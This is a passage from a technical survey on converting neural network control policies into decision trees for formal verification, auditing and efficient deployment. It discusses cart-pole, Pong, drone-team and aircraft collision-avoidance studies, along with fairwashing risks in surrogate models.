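The rest of the encoding is as follows:

1. Write the permitted start states as inequalities on x₀ and v₀.
2. For every time step, add one rule for each leaf.
3. Add the opposite of the property, for example that x is above 2 or below −2 at some step.
4. Ask a solver for numbers that satisfy all of this at once.

If no such numbers exist, the property holds. If the solver finds some, they describe a counterexample, which is a run that breaks the property. The work grows quickly with the length of the run because each step multiplies the number of possible leaf sequences. A tree with six leaves allows about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ sequences over 20 steps. Solvers can rule out most of them without trying each one, but long runs remain difficult.

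### VIPER's proofs

Bastani and colleagues proved properties of several VIPER trees in their 2018 paper. They had no model of Atari Pong, so for that game they could check only single decisions. For five random states, they calculated how far the inputs could move before the 769-node tree changed its action. Each state took just under 2.9 seconds. Reluplex, then a leading tool for verifying neural networks, took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the same states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour. Tree size also affected the time, with the 7,967-node tree from DAgger taking 36 to 40 seconds per state.

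The tree's source network reads screen images, so Bastani and colleagues trained a separate network on the tree's inputs for Reluplex to check. The test therefore didn't compare the tree with its own source network, and it is also eight years old. The current tools in the survey by Marzari and colleagues include Marabou, which extends Reluplex, and α,β-CROWN, which calculates bounds on a network's outputs and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose. Trees have become faster to check too, because Chen and colleagues' method needs no linear program for each leaf.

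The simplified Pong, with a wall in place of the opponent, was easier to model because five numbers describe its state and the ball moves in straight lines between bounces. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that the tree never loses. They couldn't write out infinitely many steps, so they tried to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies after each return, so the tree never loses.

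The 31-node tree had played perfectly in testing, but the solver, Z3, found a case where it can lose. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The source network didn't lose in this case, so the conversion had introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues add that they can't know whether the network has other losing cases. One of their repairs added a test at the top of the tree, which picks a safer action in the region where the failure began. The other made the paddle one unit longer, which changes the game instead of the policy. Z3 proved that either repair was enough, and each check took less than 5 seconds.

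Cart-pole's physics isn't linear, so the proof used a linear approximation. With it, the solver Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that a tree keeps the pole up for the first ten steps of a 200-step episode.

Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the system settles at the goal from any state near it. A perfect score doesn't require stability, because the pole can sway without ever falling. Neither the source network nor its tree was stable, so they switched to a different teacher, a controller calculated from the equations of motion, and extracted from it a three-node tree with a linear formula in each leaf.

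The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else nearby, and always decreasing as the system moves. The energy of a pendulum with friction is a rough example. Finding the region where the function has these properties took 3.9 seconds. The region includes every state in which all four variables are within 0.03 of their goal values, though the proof again uses an approximation of the physics. This is a sound example of verifying a tree, but the tree didn't come from a neural network.

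### Cart-pole beyond ten steps

In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) extracted 21 new trees with VIPER for the standard cart-pole task and tried to verify them for 200 steps. None passed, and 20 of them had actual runs that failed. The three trees with the highest returns all passed a ten-step check, which was too short to reveal the failures. One of these three fails from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 0.01% chance of including a failure.

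König and colleagues follow boxes of states forward in time instead of giving a solver all the steps at once. Suppose the example cart starts at rest between x = 0.4 and x = 0.6. The tree's test at 0.5 cuts this box in two, and the cart is pushed right in one part and left in the other. Two steps later, both parts span 0.5, so the next decision cuts them into four. On cart-pole, the number of boxes often grew until the computer ran out of memory.

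When the true set of next states is not a box, the method uses a slightly larger box that contains it. The extra states in that box can cause a false "unsafe" result, but a "safe" result is always a proof. The calculation also accounts for rounding errors.

König and colleagues also used failed proofs to improve trees, this time ones trained directly with SYMPOL. They traced each box where the proof failed back to earlier states and started half of the new training episodes there. On cart-pole, the average number of steps they could prove safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, though the average return fell from 496 to 423. On mountain car, 53 of 60 attempts produced a tree that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every permitted start. Retraining from ordinary starting states and checking again succeeded in 46 of 60 attempts, so the traced-back states helped but weren't essential.

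### Tree ensembles and the networks that taught them

A fairer comparison between trees and networks came in 2024. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, trained tree ensembles to imitate neural networks and then verified both the ensembles and their teachers with the same method:

1. Sort the states into groups using a few yes/no statements, such as "at least one storage rack is empty".
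2. For each pair of groups, ask a solver whether the policy can move from some state in one group to some state in the other.
3. Look for a path from a start group to an unsafe group. If there is none, the policy is safe for runs of any length.
4. If there is a path, check whether a real run can follow it. The path may be impossible because it combines moves from different states in the same group. In that case, add statements that split the groups further and repeat.

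Step 2 used Veritas as the solver for the ensembles and Marabou for the networks. Every ensemble except one for a delivery task was faster to verify than its teacher network, often by orders of magnitude. Some took seconds, while the check of the teacher had not finished by the 12-hour limit. In most tasks, the ensembles agreed with their teachers in nearly every state and reached the goal about as often.

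Part of the speed comes from Veritas, a solver specialised for tree ensembles. With the general-purpose solvers Z3 and Gurobi, the method was competitive only on the smallest problems. Earlier results showed that ensembles are hard to analyse in the worst case, but that didn't prevent proofs here.

### A team of drones

The policies so far control a single agent. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) verify policies for a team of simulated drones. Five drones move on a 20 × 20 grid and try to capture three stationary targets within 200 steps. Each drone can send one of 128 messages to other drones within eight cells. The source networks control both movement and messages.

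Farooq and Iqbal used CART to fit trees to 100,000 examples from the networks' own episodes. Trees trained on the 14 numbers that each drone observes agreed with the networks only 78.2% of the time. Farooq and Iqbal then added features such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones in range, for a total of 50 candidate features. Agreement rose to 97.9%, with about 1,800 internal nodes per drone.

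They then translated the trees into the language of PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in systems involving chance. PRISM needs a finite number of states, so every test has to use whole numbers. On a grid, "distance at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance at most 12", which is equivalent.

Because some leaves contain training examples with different actions, the translated model takes a leaf's main action with a certain probability (0.94 on average) and a random alternative otherwise. Modelling all five drones at once would produce too many combined states, so Farooq and Iqbal model two at a time, with about 160,000 states per pair, and represent the other drones' behaviour by probabilities estimated from 1,000 simulated episodes. Adding the collision probabilities of all ten pairs gives an upper limit on the probability of any collision in the team, if each pair's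 probability is right.

The whole check took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven. The five-drone team met 16 of 18 properties, including all five safety properties. The table includes the two failures, and its last column comes from 10,000 simulated episodes with the original networks.

| Property | Required | Tree model | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
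| Any drone crosses the boundary | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep their distance | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Deadlock | At most 2% | 0.8% | Not given |
| Drones always stay connected | At least 90% | 94.3% | Not given |
| At least one target captured | At least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| All targets captured within 200 steps | At least 50% | 43.8% (failed) | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | At least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |
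| Drones take on different roles | At least 75% | 68.8% (failed) | Not given |

Two of the paper's results are inconsistent. One property requires a probability of at least 70% that the drones capture three or more targets, and another concerns capturing all targets within 200 steps. These are the same event, because there are only three targets and every property without its own time limit covers 200 steps. Yet the paper counts one property as met and gives a probability of 43.8% for the other, so at least one of the definitions or results must be wrong.

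The error estimate for seven drones also contains a mistake. Farooq and Iqbal allow for an error of up to 0.08 percentage points in each of 21 pairs, or 1.68 points in total, and conclude that the collision risk stays well below 1%. But adding 1.68 points to the estimated risk of 0.41% gives an upper limit of 2.09%.

### Does the proof apply to the network?

If the drones flew with the trees, the PRISM results would at least be about the policy in use. But Farooq and Iqbal want to draw conclusions about the networks, and the trees aren't exact copies of them. The ensembles by Jain and colleagues show how such a conclusion can be wrong. One of their source networks steers a small robot and can drive it into a wall. The ensembles trained to imitate this network are provably safe because they turn at the last step before the wall, so anyone who applied the proof to the network would wrongly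 declare it safe. Jain and colleagues attribute this difference to coincidence, since nothing in the training encouraged the ensembles to differ from the network there.

The proof carries over if one can limit how much the two policies differ. Farooq and Iqbal derive such a limit. If the tree disagrees with the network in a share ε of states and an episode has H steps, then:

probability of a bad event with the network ≤ probability with the tree + H × ε

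The two policies do the same thing until their first disagreement, and the chance of any disagreement during the episode is at most H × ε. For the drones, this is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2. As Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge, this bound is useless, because a probability can't exceed 1. To guarantee a collision probability below 1% this way, the tree would have to disagree with the network in at most about one state in 29,000.

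The paper relies on the simulation instead. The networks did slightly better than the tree model on all six properties compared, and the safety results differed by at most 0.6 points. The paper says these safety differences are within the 95% confidence intervals, but each is larger than the margin printed next to it. The simulation also left out two of the five safety properties.

For the three that it covered, the simulation is good evidence about the networks, but it would be equally good without the trees. A collision rate of 0.2% in 10,000 episodes makes a true rate above 1% very unlikely, whatever PRISM calculates for the trees. The simulated rate is still a statistical estimate for the starting positions in the simulation. Farooq and Iqbal say clearly that they verify an abstraction, and they don't claim that its results are conservative.

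#### Bounding the difference

An exact conversion, such as the one by Chang and colleagues, gives the same outputs as the original policy. When the copy is only approximate, it may be possible to calculate the largest difference between their outputs. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) does this for a large network and a smaller version of it. It joins the two into a single network that outputs the difference between them, then calculates how large this difference can be over a set of inputs. A safety proof can then use the smaller network and allow for that difference.

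This works well for continuous outputs such as a steering angle, where a small difference usually has a small effect. It helps less with a tree that chooses between left and right. If the boundary between the two actions is even slightly out of place, the tree and the network will take opposite actions in some states.

For networks that read camera images, even calculating the largest difference is impractical. Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) estimate it statistically in *Bridging Dimensions*. They train small networks to imitate the large one using physical variables such as position and velocity, and calculate which states the system can reach under the small networks. They then run both controllers from the same random starts and record how far apart the two paths get. Conformal calibration, which *Auto* uses for its guard, turns these distances into a limit. With 99 starts, the limit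 is the 95th smallest distance, and the two paths from a new random start will stay within that distance of each other with a probability of at least 95%. They enlarge the set of reachable states by this limit. If the enlarged set still meets the requirement, the large network also meets it with high confidence.

Geng and colleagues tested this on a pendulum, mountain car and cart-pole. The guarantee applies to random starting states rather than all of them, so it could easily miss a fault as rare as the one König and colleagues found in 12 of 100 million cases.

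### Checking the network directly

If the environment has a manageable number of states, there is no need to convert the network at all. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, present a tool that works as follows:

1. Begin with the start state and ask the network for its action.
2. Add every state that can follow from this action, with its probability.
3. Ask the network for its action in each new state, and continue until no new states appear.
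4. Use the Storm model checker to calculate the probability of the event in question.

The result applies to the network itself, so it doesn't have to be transferred from a compiled policy. The tool uses only the network's outputs, so it works with any architecture. It can also ignore states that the policy never reaches. In a game where a taxi must transport passengers without running out of fuel, the full model has 8,576 states, but a trained network reaches only 252.

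The reduction isn't always so large. In a game about avoiding two obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid, the policy still reaches a million of about 1.08 million states. But it cuts the transitions from 119 million to 29 million, which was enough for Storm to finish the check after running out of memory on the full model. Building the reduced model took about 52 minutes, and checking it took less than four. On a 12 × 12 grid, with about three million states, the check failed. These figures come from a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

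Gross and colleagues always use the network's most likely action. A deployed network that samples its actions from its probabilities follows a different policy, so the result may not apply to it. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) describes a version of the method for networks that sample.

A tool can also calculate the best and worst results that any policy could achieve in the model, which helps in judging whether a requirement can be met. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) notes that this calculation becomes infeasible in large environments. Checking a single policy can remain feasible in larger environments because the tool builds fewer states.

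#### High accuracy and a broken requirement

Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, used COOL-MC on small networks whose weights were not trained but written directly by a language model from a description of the task. In one task, a taxi had to complete two jobs and, until then, have at least four units of fuel whenever it carried a passenger.

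In one of the six runs, the first network picked an optimal action in only 37.9% of states but met the requirement with probability 1. After receiving a list of the states with wrong actions, the language model edited the weights, which raised accuracy to 98.4% but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. The language model then received the model checker's result and examples of the network's decisions, and its next edit restored the probability to 1.

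The taxi always starts in the same state, so one wrong action on its route can violate the requirement. Wrong actions in states it never reaches don't matter. In another experiment, two networks with only 39% accuracy completed both jobs with certainty.

A fidelity score for a compiled tree has the same weakness as the accuracy of these networks, even though the networks aren't compiled and their accuracy measures agreement with the best actions instead of with a source model. It is safer to recheck any requirement that matters after every change to the policy, including changes that raise fidelity.

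A model checker doesn't reveal faults outside the property it checks. Gross tested six networks that complete two jobs with certainty to see whether they also complete a third. Four completed it every time, and the other two never did.

### Which route to take

When a tree will replace the network, a solver can verify the tree directly. However, the cart-pole results suggest that a proof over continuous states may run out of memory before 100 steps, even with four variables. An argument that repeats, as in the simplified Pong, avoids this limit but takes some ingenuity to find. The engineer can also repair a tree by hand and, if it is small, verify it again within seconds.

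When the network will stay in use, it makes sense to check it directly wherever possible. For a finite model of up to one or two million states, the best choice is to query the network in every reachable state. A tree offers little advantage there because the tool only needs the action in each state. COOL-MC handles one agent at a time, which is why Farooq and Iqbal used trees for their drones. For a single decision with continuous inputs, tools such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN can analyse the network without a model of the environment.

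An exact tree is worth trying for a small network with few inputs when a proof has to cover many steps. An approximate tree is more useful for finding faults. If the solver finds a counterexample for the tree, running the network from the same starting state takes almost no time and shows whether the network fails too.

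## Auditing with a compiled policy

A verification tool checks only the properties that someone has written down, so an auditor who reads the policy can notice faults that the tool would miss.

### What an auditor can do with a tree

The simplest task is to trace one decision. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, give an example from lunar lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land gently. The lander has a vertical velocity of −0.58, so it is falling, and an angular velocity of −0.05. The tree makes three tests:

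1. Is the vertical velocity at most −0.05? Yes.
2. Is the angular velocity at most 0.02? Yes.
3. Is the vertical velocity at most −0.1? Yes, so fire the main engine.

The third test makes the first redundant, so the rule is to fire the main engine when the vertical velocity is at most −0.1 and the angular velocity is at most 0.02. An engineer can judge whether that rule is sensible. However, Qian and colleagues printed only the top three levels of their trees, and the tree they evaluated is larger. Tests below the third level could lead to a different action, so an auditor needs the full tree.

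An auditor can also list every situation that leads to an action by collecting the leaves with that action. The six-leaf cart tree from the first section pushes left in three situations:

- x is above 1.5
- x is between 0.5 and 1.5, and v is above −1.5
- x is between −0.5 and 0.5, and v is above 0.5

However long a path is, its tests reduce to at most one lower and one upper limit for each input.

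Checking for forbidden inputs is even easier. If no test in the tree uses an input, changing that input alone can't change the action. But the tree may still use other inputs that reveal much the same information.

Finally, an auditor can ask for a rule to be changed, as with the line of code that made the Seaquest submarine rescue its divers. Each change needs a record of its effect on the policy's performance. The pruning procedure in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* records this for every cut it accepts, and engineers could do the same for manual edits.

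### Faults that extracted trees have exposed

Bastani and colleagues (2017) tested whether a tree would expose a fault they already knew about. They trained random forests, which are ensembles of trees, to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months. The inputs wrongly included the time until the cancer returned, which gives away the answer. They did this for ten random splits of the data and extracted a seven-node tree each time. All ten trees used the invalid input, six of them in the first test.

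In a second experiment, the forests predicted students' grades on a 20-point scale, with gender as one of the inputs. Gender appeared in seven of the ten extracted trees, always below the first few levels. Bastani and colleagues found that predictions for male and female students differed by 0.31 to 0.70 points in the seven forests whose trees included gender, and by 0.11 to 0.32 points in the other three. The trees that included gender therefore generally came from the forests that depended on it more, but an auditor who relied on the other three trees would have missed a weaker dependence.

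The trees also showed which students were affected. In five of the seven trees, gender mattered for students with low grades in another class. In the two trees with the largest effects, a subgroup of just over a third of the students accounted for about two thirds of the overall difference. Ranking the inputs by importance would not have revealed this.

#### Shortcuts in network security

*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) audits published systems that classify internet traffic. Its tool, Trustee, fits trees to a model's outputs, picks the most faithful one and keeps only the branches that handle the most inputs. An expert then reads the resulting tree and tests any suspicion on the original model. These systems don't control anything, but an auditor can read a policy's tree in the same way.

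One of the models was a neural network that used the first 784 bytes of each recording to recognise traffic from virtual private networks (VPNs) with almost perfect accuracy. The tree extracted from it had only three tests, each on a single byte, and agreed with the network on every test case.

Those bytes had nothing to do with how VPNs work. About 90% of the VPN recordings lacked a header that all the other recordings had, so the same position held different kinds of information. Byte 49, for example, usually identified the transport protocol in VPN recordings and was part of a hardware address in the others.

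Jacobs and colleagues then altered bytes in the VPN recordings to resemble other traffic. If the network had worked like the tree, changing the three bytes would have made it misclassify every VPN recording. The table gives the network's F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of cases it detects.

| Altered bytes | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
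| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

The tree correctly showed that the network relied on shortcuts, but altering the three bytes made no difference because the network could use other shortcuts. Its performance fell to about the level of a coin flip only after the researchers altered the first 128 bytes.

Another model was a random forest that detected 13 kinds of attack. One was Heartbleed, in which an attacker tricks a server into sending back data from its memory. The full tree compiled from the forest had 899 nodes, but its first test alone identified every Heartbleed attack by the size of the server's largest packet. When Jacobs and colleagues removed that input, the next most important one was the total time between the server's packets. This was unusually long because the attackers in the data set had never closed their connections.

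The researchers generated 1,000 new attacks that did close the connection, and the forest missed all of them. The packets were about as large as before, so the tree's first test would still have caught these attacks, and reading the first tree alone would not have exposed the weakness.

A third system had an F1 score of 0.999 on the data set its developers used, but averaged 0.282 on traffic from a university campus. Its tree relied on a packet field that distinguished computers inside the test network from those outside, where all the attacks came from.

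Jacobs and colleagues could audit only the few systems whose code and data were public, and they caution that these don't represent the whole field. The method also depends on the reader's expertise, since someone who didn't know the layout of a network packet would have learned nothing from a test on byte 49.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a separate model built to explain another one must be wrong somewhere, because if it always agreed with the original, nobody would need the original. If it agrees 90% of the time, its explanations are wrong the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which ones are wrong can't rely on any of them.

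Rudin also points out that two models can give the same outputs for different reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether people will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the program's predictions, found that the simple model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. She replies that COMPAS may use only inputs such as age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data.

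Both points apply when the network keeps running. The VPN tree agreed with its network on every test case but still misrepresented what the network needed. This matters less when the auditor is looking for a fault, because the tree only has to suggest an experiment to run on the network. To approve the network, the auditor would have to assume that the tree leaves out nothing important. As Jacobs and colleagues put it, one confirmed shortcut shows that a model can't be trusted, but finding none doesn't show that it can.

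Knowing where the tree is unreliable helps an auditor. *ReasonX* (2026) measures fidelity for each leaf, as the estimated probability that the original model gives the same output there. This reveals weak leaves that a high overall figure can hide. According to *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), the same explanation can get different scores depending on which inputs the tester uses, so an auditor should check fidelity on the kinds of input that matter for the decision.

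When the tree replaces the network, Rudin's objection mostly no longer applies. The path through the tree is then the actual calculation that chose the action, so there is no other model for it to misrepresent. Replacing the network is also close to Rudin's recommendation to use a model that people can understand in the first place. She thinks such a model usually loses little accuracy when the inputs are meaningful. For policies, the loss varies, as the trees for half-cheetah and the two-legged walker showed.

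A tree that runs can still be hard to understand if the reader doesn't know what its inputs mean. Qian and colleagues' trees for the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man test 16 numbers that a neural network calculates from the screen. One path picks action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. When Qian and colleagues asked a language model to explain this decision in plain words, it could only repeat which features were above or below their thresholds. The network also has to keep running to calculate the features, and the tree doesn't explain how it does so.

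### Equally faithful trees with different stories

Several trees can agree with a network equally often and still describe it differently. Here are two possible descriptions of the cart policy from the first section:

- Push left if x is above 0.5, otherwise right.
- Push left if x is above 0.5 and v is above −1.5, otherwise right.

The first is the one-test tree with 88% fidelity, and the second has the same fidelity. An auditor who saw only the first would wrongly conclude that the policy ignores velocity.

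The problem is worse when two inputs nearly always change together, like the heights of the ball and the opponent in Pong. A tree that follows the opponent could have almost the same fidelity as one that follows the ball, even though it relies on the wrong object.

Two trees that each have a fidelity of 95% can disagree with each other in up to 10% of the tested states. Jacobs and colleagues measured this by extracting a tree from the Heartbleed classifier 50 times with the same settings. Most of the trees agreed closely, but a few agreed with the others only about 80% of the time on average. Trustee therefore extracts several trees and returns the one that agrees most with the rest.

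Extracting several trees guards against one unlucky extraction, but they may all make the same mistake. An auditor can learn more by querying the network in states where the trees disagree, since at least one of them must be wrong there.

### Fairwashing

If many explanations fit about equally well, a dishonest company can choose the most flattering one. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) uses its title to mean giving a false impression that a model respects ethical values. In the paper's scenario, a company that fears an audit keeps using an unfair model but shows the auditor a fairer imitation.

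They wrote an algorithm, LaundryML, to show how easily this can be done. It searches for rule lists with a low value of:

(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Unfairness here is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. Raising β makes the search put more weight on apparent fairness, and raising λ makes it favour shorter lists.

One test used American census data from 1994 to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The original model, a random forest, scored 0.13 for unfairness between men and women. LaundryML found a rule list that scored 0.058 and agreed with the forest on 90.8% of people. Gender was the second most important input to the forest and the least important to the rule list. The deception worked less well on data about reoffending, where the best list agreed with the model only 74.8% of the time.

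High fidelity offers little protection because a surrogate can match most of a model's decisions and still hide its unfairness. Suppose a model approves loans for 300 of 1,000 men and 170 of 1,000 women, an unfairness of 0.13. A surrogate makes the same decisions, except that it also approves 130 of the women the model rejects. Its unfairness is zero, but its fidelity is still 93.5%, because it differs from the model on only 130 of 2,000 people.

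Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues repeated the attack on four data sets in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021). They found surrogates that were less than half as unfair as the original model, with fidelities above 92%, 96%, 81% and 90%. These surrogates also worked about as well on people outside the group they were built for, and on other models trained for the same task. An auditor who checks only fidelity is therefore unlikely to detect the deception.

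The 2021 paper proposes calculating the range of unfairness among all surrogates that reach a given fidelity. If that range runs from fair to very unfair, a fair-looking surrogate is little evidence that the original model is fair. A supplier could similarly make a dangerous controller look safe by penalising any tree that reveals a dangerous rule.

### What to ask for

When the network stays in use, an auditor should ask to query the running system with inputs the auditor chooses. In the loan example, the system's real decisions for the 2,000 people would show the difference between men and women without a surrogate. Examples chosen by the company are not an adequate substitute, nor is a separate copy of the model, because the copy could be fairer than the one in use.

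The auditor needs evidence that the compiled policy being run is the approved version. If the device stores the same file, comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the two copies is enough. If an engineer has rewritten the tree, the auditor can check whether both versions always give the same action. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that this takes polynomial time for two trees. For axis-aligned trees, the auditor can take every pair of leaves, one from each tree, that give different actions and check whether any input could reach both. Two trees with 1,000 leaves each have at most a million such pairs. Comparing a tree with an ensemble is NP-hard.

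An auditor without access to the device can replay its logged decisions through the approved tree. If 3,000 randomly chosen decisions all match the tree's, the true mismatch rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, provided the logs are genuine.

### When a tree is too large to read

Nobody has established a general size limit. Jacobs and colleagues found the 899-node tree largely impossible to understand and suggest starting with ten branches. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can keep only about five to nine things in mind at once. The limit also depends on the task. Following one decision through a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves takes only ten comparisons, but an auditor who wants to know everything the tree does has to read 1,024 rules.

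Kohler and colleagues intended their two 2025 measures as stand-ins for readability, because studies with human readers are expensive. Time per decision represents the effort of working out one action by hand, and program length the effort of reading the whole policy. Trees took less time per decision, but small networks were sometimes shorter.

In their 2024 experiments, Kohler and colleagues rewrote every policy in the same plain Python because the measurements would otherwise mostly reflect the software. Trees took 79 microseconds per decision on average as plain Python programs, and 236 in a standard machine-learning library.

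The results broadly match earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than models based on equations. But neither measure accounts for what the inputs mean. Renaming "vertical velocity" to "feature 13" makes a tree much harder to read without changing its decision time. For the same reason, Ringer and Tokic warn that a large tree with clear inputs may be easier to read than a small one. They call for user studies to check their measure, the number of leaves.

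Qian and colleagues gave 50 people a tree for Ms. Pac-Man and four game situations. The participants worked out which action the tree would pick, then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The printed tree starts by testing feature 13, but the questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, so the participants may have used a different tree.

The study also measures only whether people can follow a path and how much they trust the result. People can follow a path correctly in a tree that contains a serious fault, and they may trust it more than they should. A better test for auditing would be to plant known faults, as Bastani and colleagues did with the cancer data, and count how many of them readers find.

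## Fitting the runtime: speed, memory and the aircraft collision tables

A compiled policy still has to run on a real device. Trees have made some learned policies practical on web pages and network cards, where a neural network is too large or too slow. In aircraft collision avoidance, researchers did the reverse, replacing a table with neural networks because the table was too large for the aircraft's computers.

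### Trees for video players and data centres

A streaming service cuts each video into chunks of a few seconds and stores every chunk at several bitrates. Before each download, the player picks a bitrate. A higher bitrate looks better, but if the connection slows, the player runs out of stored video and playback stalls. Pensieve is a neural network that makes this choice. According to *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (2026), it receives 25 numbers, including the speeds of the last eight downloads, and picks one of six bitrates from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second.

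Running Pensieve in a web browser requires downloading its network first. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (2019) presents Metis, which converts such networks into trees. At 1,200 kilobits per second, the network's 1,370 KB added 9.36 seconds to the page's load time. The tree added 0.06 seconds and needed about a quarter of the extra memory. With 200 leaves, it lowered a standard quality score, which rewards high bitrates and penalises stalls and sudden changes, by less than 0.6%, so it kept nearly all of Pensieve's gain of about 14% over earlier methods.

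The tree also copied one of Pensieve's faults. On a steady connection of 3,000 kilobits per second, the best bitrate is always 2,850, but Pensieve picked it only 0.4% of the time and kept switching between 1,850 and 4,300. The researchers added more examples of the bitrates that Pensieve rarely picked to the tree's training data, and the new tree scored about 1% higher than Pensieve.

*PiTree* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2019) converted three video bitrate algorithms into decision trees, with an average performance loss of less than 3%. Adding a tree with 100 leaves increased the page size from 381 to 383 KB. *PiTree* trained the trees in a loop like DAgger's, but measured error as the squared difference between the tree's bitrate and the original algorithm's. If the original algorithm picks 300 kbps, the error for a tree that picks 4,300 kbps is about 79 times as large as for one that picks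 750 kbps.

The original algorithm could instead run on the streaming company's servers. Meng and colleagues measured 20 to 1,000 decisions per second on each server core, so a million viewers who each need a decision every four seconds would occupy 250 to 12,500 cores. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) replaces the greedy method of building trees for this task with a search that guarantees an optimal tree. Its trees generally scored higher than both PiTree's trees and Pensieve.

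Speed can also improve the policy's results. The AuTO system uses neural networks to schedule data transfers between servers in a data centre. Each decision about a single transfer takes 62 milliseconds on average, and short transfers finish before then. Metis's tree made decisions 26.8 times faster, in about 2.3 milliseconds, so it could manage 33% more transfers in one of two workloads. When the tree also scheduled medium-sized transfers, which it had never seen in training, average completion times fell by 1.5% and 4.4% in the two workloads.

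The researchers then put the tree on a network card with its own small processor. The implementation took about 1,000 lines of code, and each decision took 9.37 microseconds. A neural network would be very hard to run on such a card because of the arithmetic it requires.

### Why a tree is fast, and when it loses its lead

A balanced tree with 200 leaves needs about eight comparisons per decision. A network uses all its weights, so even the small aircraft networks described below need more than 10,000 multiplications per decision. Ordinary processors handle comparisons and jumps well, and a tree written as if-statements needs no additional software.

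Hardware built for networks reduces a tree's speed advantage. The multiplications within a layer don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor (GPU) can do thousands of them at once. A tree's comparisons must run in sequence because each result determines the next test. If the GPU processes many inputs together, they soon follow different branches, and cores that share instructions have to wait for one another. A large tree can also be slow on an ordinary processor if its nodes don't fit in the fastest memory.

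Better software also makes networks faster. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Julian, Lopez and colleagues cut one network's running time from 0.32 to 0.077 milliseconds by using a faster library for matrix calculations.

A GPU doesn't help much with a small network that processes one input at a time. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, measured 33 microseconds per decision on a GPU and 20 on an ordinary processor. Sending the data to the GPU and back took more time than the faster arithmetic saved.

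### A table too large for the aircraft

ACAS X is a family of systems that warn aircraft of an impending collision and advise them how to avoid it. The version for drones, ACAS Xu, can advise turns. Every second, it gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its choice depends on seven quantities:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
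- the direction in which the intruder lies
- the intruder's heading relative to the drone's
- the drone's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in altitude
- the previous advisory

The designers calculate a score for every advisory in every state by dynamic programming. All scores start at zero, and the computer updates them repeatedly until they settle:

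Q(s, a) = reward for a in s + γ × expected value of the highest Q in the next state

Here γ is the discount factor. The reward penalises near-collisions and, to a lesser extent, unnecessary alerts.

The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing grid points where the scores change smoothly makes it 180 times smaller, leaving 120 million states with five scores each, or more than 2 GB. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) estimates that a version under 120 MB would be small enough for existing aircraft computers. Newer computers have more memory, but certifying them for flight is slow and expensive.

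Researchers tried several ways of shrinking the table. In 2016, Julian, Lopez and colleagues merged parts that were similar or mirror images of each other. An 813 MB version changed the best advisory in 0.34% of states, and a 173 MB version changed it in 11.6%. Decision trees of up to 100 MB changed the advisory in more than 6% of states. A single neural network with 600,000 weights took up 2.4 MB and changed it in about 2%.

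Trees probably did badly here because the boundaries between advisories are curved, which causes the same staircase problem as the cart's sloping boundary. Each leaf also has to store five scores instead of one action.

The network was too slow, taking 50 times as long to run as the table in the 2018 paper. ACAS Xu may face 30 intruders and has to consider several possible positions for each, so it needs hundreds of evaluations every second. Julian and colleagues therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine altitude-separation times and five previous advisories. Each has six hidden layers of 45 neurons and about 11,000 weights. Only one of these networks has to run for each state, so the new system was 3% faster than the table. Together, the 45 networks used about as much memory as the original network.

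### Training the networks to keep the best advisory

The networks have to learn both the best advisory and the scores, because ACAS Xu calculates a weighted sum of the scores over several possible states when the sensors are uncertain. When there are several intruders, it combines the scores for each one.

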